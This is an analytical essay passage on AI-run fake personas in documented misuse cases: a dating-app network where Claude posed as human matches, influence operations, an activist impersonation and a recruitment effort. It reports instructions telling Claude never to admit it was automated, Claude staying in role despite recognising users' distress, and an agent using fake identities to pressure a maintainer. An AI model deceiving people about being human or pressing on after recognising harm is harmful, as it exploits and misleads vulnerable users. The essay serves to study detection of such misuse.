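A dating-app studio in China came much closer to having a model conduct a whole romance than any operation that Gressel and colleagues' insiders described. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published on 10 September 2026, describes how the studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps, mainly for Americans, and to write messages from invented people on them. The apps promised human matches, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas.

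The remaining quarter were real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. By doing what Claude could not, they made the whole app seem genuine. A smaller model suggested three replies for them to send, and the worker tapped one. If the worker did not answer, Claude apparently could. A user might therefore get replies from two different models and then have a video call with a woman who had written none of those replies.

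The AI personas ran without human involvement. The studio instructed Claude never to admit it was automated, to deflect requests for photos and video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Anthropic compares the network to a 2025 case in which someone offered other scammers a Telegram bot that generated dating messages.

The main figures come from Anthropic alone, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026). Security researcher Matthew Gore-Kormanik has since found that several of the apps shared code and servers, according to Digital Trends' *Looking for love?*. This supports the claim that one operator ran them, but it doesn't confirm the number of personas or users.

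### Two messages a second

Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 users and about 2.36 million messages, an average of almost two messages a second. At one minute per message, about 230 people would have to work 12 hours a day for the full two weeks to write that many. The Myanmar scam division described earlier had about 260 people doing this kind of work.

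The totals average about 94 messages per user, 500 messages per persona and five users per persona. Anthropic attributes the 2.36 million messages to the personas, so the figure probably excludes the users' own messages, although CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* treats it as the total for both sides. At the pace assumed earlier, 94 messages would take two to five days, depending on whether they include the user's side of the chat.

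Even this may overstate how far a typical conversation got, because a user could talk to several personas. Anthropic doesn't report how many personas each user talked to, and the estimate depends heavily on that number.

| Personas per user | Conversations | Messages per conversation | Users per persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 94 | 5 |
| 5 | 125,000 | 19 | 27 |
| 10 | 250,000 | 9 | 53 |

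The average also doesn't show how much users differed. If nine in ten gave up after 20 messages, the other 2,500 would have averaged about 760 each, or 55 a day. Such heavy users would have given the personas far more chances to contradict themselves, but the published totals can't show whether there were any.

A two-week count also can't show that any relationship lasted longer than two weeks. Some conversations probably began before the count or continued after it. Digital Trends reports that several apps stayed in the stores for months after Anthropic discovered the network, but an app can operate for months even if most of its users leave within days. Anthropic hasn't published the time between the first and last message in each conversation, which would be much more informative.

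The apps' prices gave people a reason to leave early. One user told CNA that $10 bought 500 coins, enough for about ten minutes of texting. At that price, texting for ten minutes a day would cost $900 over 90 days. Users also had to pay to ask a persona about its past, which probably discouraged them from testing its story.

The studio earned money from the start of a conversation, whereas a romance-baiting scam makes most of its money at the end. Ma Rui, a technology analyst, told CNA that the apps were mainly trying to keep people chatting, not to take $20,000 from someone's retirement account. A user who saw through a persona after a week had already paid, so the studio had much less need than a scammer to keep a story believable for months.

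### What the personas had to remember

Anthropic doesn't explain how the apps stored a persona's history or past conversations. It says the studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, so at least some information about each user was kept outside the chat text.

Max Aurel, a logistics worker from Chicago who used one of the apps, Romi, told CNA that the replies he received drew on his profile, including details about his job. A model can do this without remembering earlier messages, by reading the profile before each reply.

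The studio may not have needed a memory scaffold. At 25 tokens each, 94 messages come to about 2,400 tokens and 760 come to 19,000, so Claude could have read the whole conversation before every reply, even with the user's messages added. It is not known whether the studio paid for this.

If the studio gave Claude only a brief description of each persona, a persona could also have told different users conflicting things, as in the example of Helen, Tom and Susan. But most users were strangers to each other and had little chance to compare what they had been told.

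### The same answer from every match

Aurel deleted Romi after half a day. Someone always replied within about 30 seconds, whatever the hour, and people whose profiles he had never selected wrote to him first. Another user, a Texas construction worker whom CNA calls Aurelio Calix, took longer to become suspicious. His matches looked like ordinary people and talked about music, work and children. He said the conversations felt personal and real.

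Calix eventually sent all his matches the same message, asking for a date or a video call if they were real. They all replied that they would rather stay on the app. He cancelled a week after subscribing.

Each reply was plausible by itself, and none had to conflict with anything that persona had said before. Calix found the deception by comparing personas. Their similar excuses are a simple case of the linked errors discussed earlier, and probably arose because the studio had given every persona the same instruction. More varied excuses would have made the deception harder to detect, but none of the AI personas could have accepted a live video call.

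Neither man reported a contradiction, but one had only half a day to notice any and the other only a week. CNA also couldn't verify which of the messages they received came from an AI. The two men are a tiny sample of 25,000 people, and users who never became suspicious would have had no reason to complain.

The closest thing to a contradiction was reported by Gore-Kormanik, who investigated the apps for The Verge. According to NDTV's *Dating App Scams Use Gig Workers, AI Chatbots To Deceive Thousands*, he received a video call from a match named Jennifer that showed only a moving curtain. She then complimented his voice in a message, although his microphone had been off. Anthropic says the apps used pre-recorded "video" when no real person was available, which would explain the mistake. The software that wrote the message probably had no information about the call, and giving a model the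 full text of a conversation would not prevent this kind of error.

The studio's list of users who became suspicious would be better evidence than any of these anecdotes. Dividing the number of people on it by the total number of users would show what share of real targets became suspicious, and the messages just before each entry might show what had gone wrong. Anthropic mentions the list but not how many people were on it.

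### A model that would not drop the role

Claude stayed in the persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the invented person.

This weakens the earlier suggestion that a newer model might ruin a deception by admitting it is an AI. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in any single conversation revealed that the user had been promised a human. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sampled users asked directly whether they were talking to a machine, so a user who kept asking might still have gotten the model to admit it.

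Staying in the role also doesn't show that a persona's claims about itself were consistent.

### Political personas

Influence operations, which covertly try to shape public opinion, can run false identities for longer than the two weeks recorded on the dating apps. They usually require less memory because most of their personas post to the public instead of building relationships with particular people.

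In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real users, according to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*. That averages hundreds of users per persona, so most of the contact was probably brief.

Later operations were larger. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, some under the names of invented journalists. Most of the content Anthropic found attracted little attention from real people.

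This network deliberately rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Readers of one site were unlikely to see the other version, and the sites claimed to be independent, so contradictions between them were unlikely to expose the network. Its survival is therefore poor evidence that a model can keep a single persona consistent.

An Istanbul technology company sold access to a platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia. In a separate operation, a user whom Anthropic links to officials in the United Arab Emirates managed about 300 fake influencers. He gave Claude the same file describing the mission in hundreds of sessions. Such a file can keep the political line consistent, but like a persona's fixed biography, it doesn't record what any one account has told a particular reader.

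The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit was no better a test of memory. If its 1,783 comments came from at least two dozen accounts, the accounts averaged at most about 75 comments each. It is unclear from the reports cited earlier whether any single account claimed two incompatible identities.

### Private conversations with chosen targets

In two cases in Anthropic's report, the operators used Claude in private conversations with people they had chosen, which is closer to a handler's work.

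In the first, an operation linked to an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, impersonated a real activist. Its operators had a Claude-based agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved.

Impersonating a real person is in one way harder than inventing a persona, because the activist's contacts may remember private conversations that his posts don't mention. They can also ask him about the messages if they reach him another way. The agent had long-term memory files, but Anthropic says these held instructions, such as banned words and approved sources. It doesn't say whether the files also recorded what the false activist had told each contact, nor does it say how many days the conversations lasted.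 People supervised much of the operation, and a committee approved content, but it isn't clear whether anyone checked each live message.

The second case resembles the Special Competitive Studies Project's AI case officer. An operator working in Chinese used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units, and offered some of them money for information. Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the operator is a contractor for state security. Claude wrote messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deceptive messages for mistakes in dialect, military terms and psychology.

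The recruitment effort lasted several days, and Anthropic suspects that the operator was preparing to hand the results to a human case officer. The plan in SCSP's fictional case is almost the same, with an officer taking over after about a week of messages. SCSP also makes the larger claim that one AI could manage hundreds of recruitments for months, but there is no comparable example here. The operator knew no Arabic, so he depended on the model for the wording, but he could follow the translated conversation and notice if the facts changed.

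An agent can also use several identities against one person. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer rejected the code.

### A five-year-old persona

The longest-lived persona belongs to a Russian-speaking man who posed as a patriotic American veteran on Telegram. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* traces his channel to February 2021. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers, and he hoped to draw them into cryptocurrency fraud.

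The man used AI only for about eight months before Trend Micro discovered the operation in May 2026. At first he mainly forwarded posts from other channels, and from 2023 he shared links to news stories with a few political keywords. He began using AI in September 2025, first for images and later for complete posts. The task was also easy, because the persona commented on each day's news in a fixed style and had little need to recall earlier conversations.

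Google's Gemini normally sent each draft to the man for approval, but he could also let the software publish automatically. He left it running while he apparently slept, then found that it had posted every 20 minutes through the night and that Russian slang had slipped into the English posts. He had Gemini restrict the posting hours. The slang leaked into the persona from the operator, who gave Gemini his instructions in Russian. Separate memories for each persona would not prevent this kind of leak.

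### How the networks came to light

| Operation | Personas | Known duration | Human role | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | More than 4,700 | Two weeks counted | Workers made video calls, but AI personas ran alone | Unusual number of requests to Claude |
| French agency | About 70 news sites and 320 X accounts | At least four months | Operators set the political slant | Near-identical articles and shared hosting |
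| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 | Not reported | Operators chose targets and messages | Anthropic's detection systems |
| Emirati operation | About 300 | Not reported | One user directed Claude | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| Reddit experiment | Dozens | Four months | Researchers reviewed comments | Researchers told the moderators |
| Telegram veteran | One | Five years, about eight months with AI | Owner approved posts or let them run | Owner left his files exposed |

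On 11 September 2025, the French agency's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes, which exposed the network. NDTV reports that Anthropic found the dating-app network after noticing one account's enormous number of daily requests. In both cases, the investigators could see a pattern across the network that someone talking to a single persona could not see.

No one exposed any of these operations by catching a persona in a contradiction. This is weak evidence that contradictions were rare. Anthropic sees what operators ask its model to do, but it says it can't see what happens in an influence operation after the content is posted. Targets who noticed a contradiction may also have left without telling anyone.

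An AI company would also have much more trouble spotting a handler with fewer personas by message volume. Fifty personas that each wrote 20 messages a day would send 1,000 in total, compared with about 169,000 a day on the dating apps. The personas' mistakes might therefore matter more for detection.

Personas that rely on one supplier can all lose their model at once, as thousands did when Anthropic banned the studio's accounts. The deception may have continued, because at least one of the apps, Kira, was still on Google Play on 17 September, according to NDTV. If Kira's personas switched to another company's model, its users had an unusually good chance of noticing a change in writing style.
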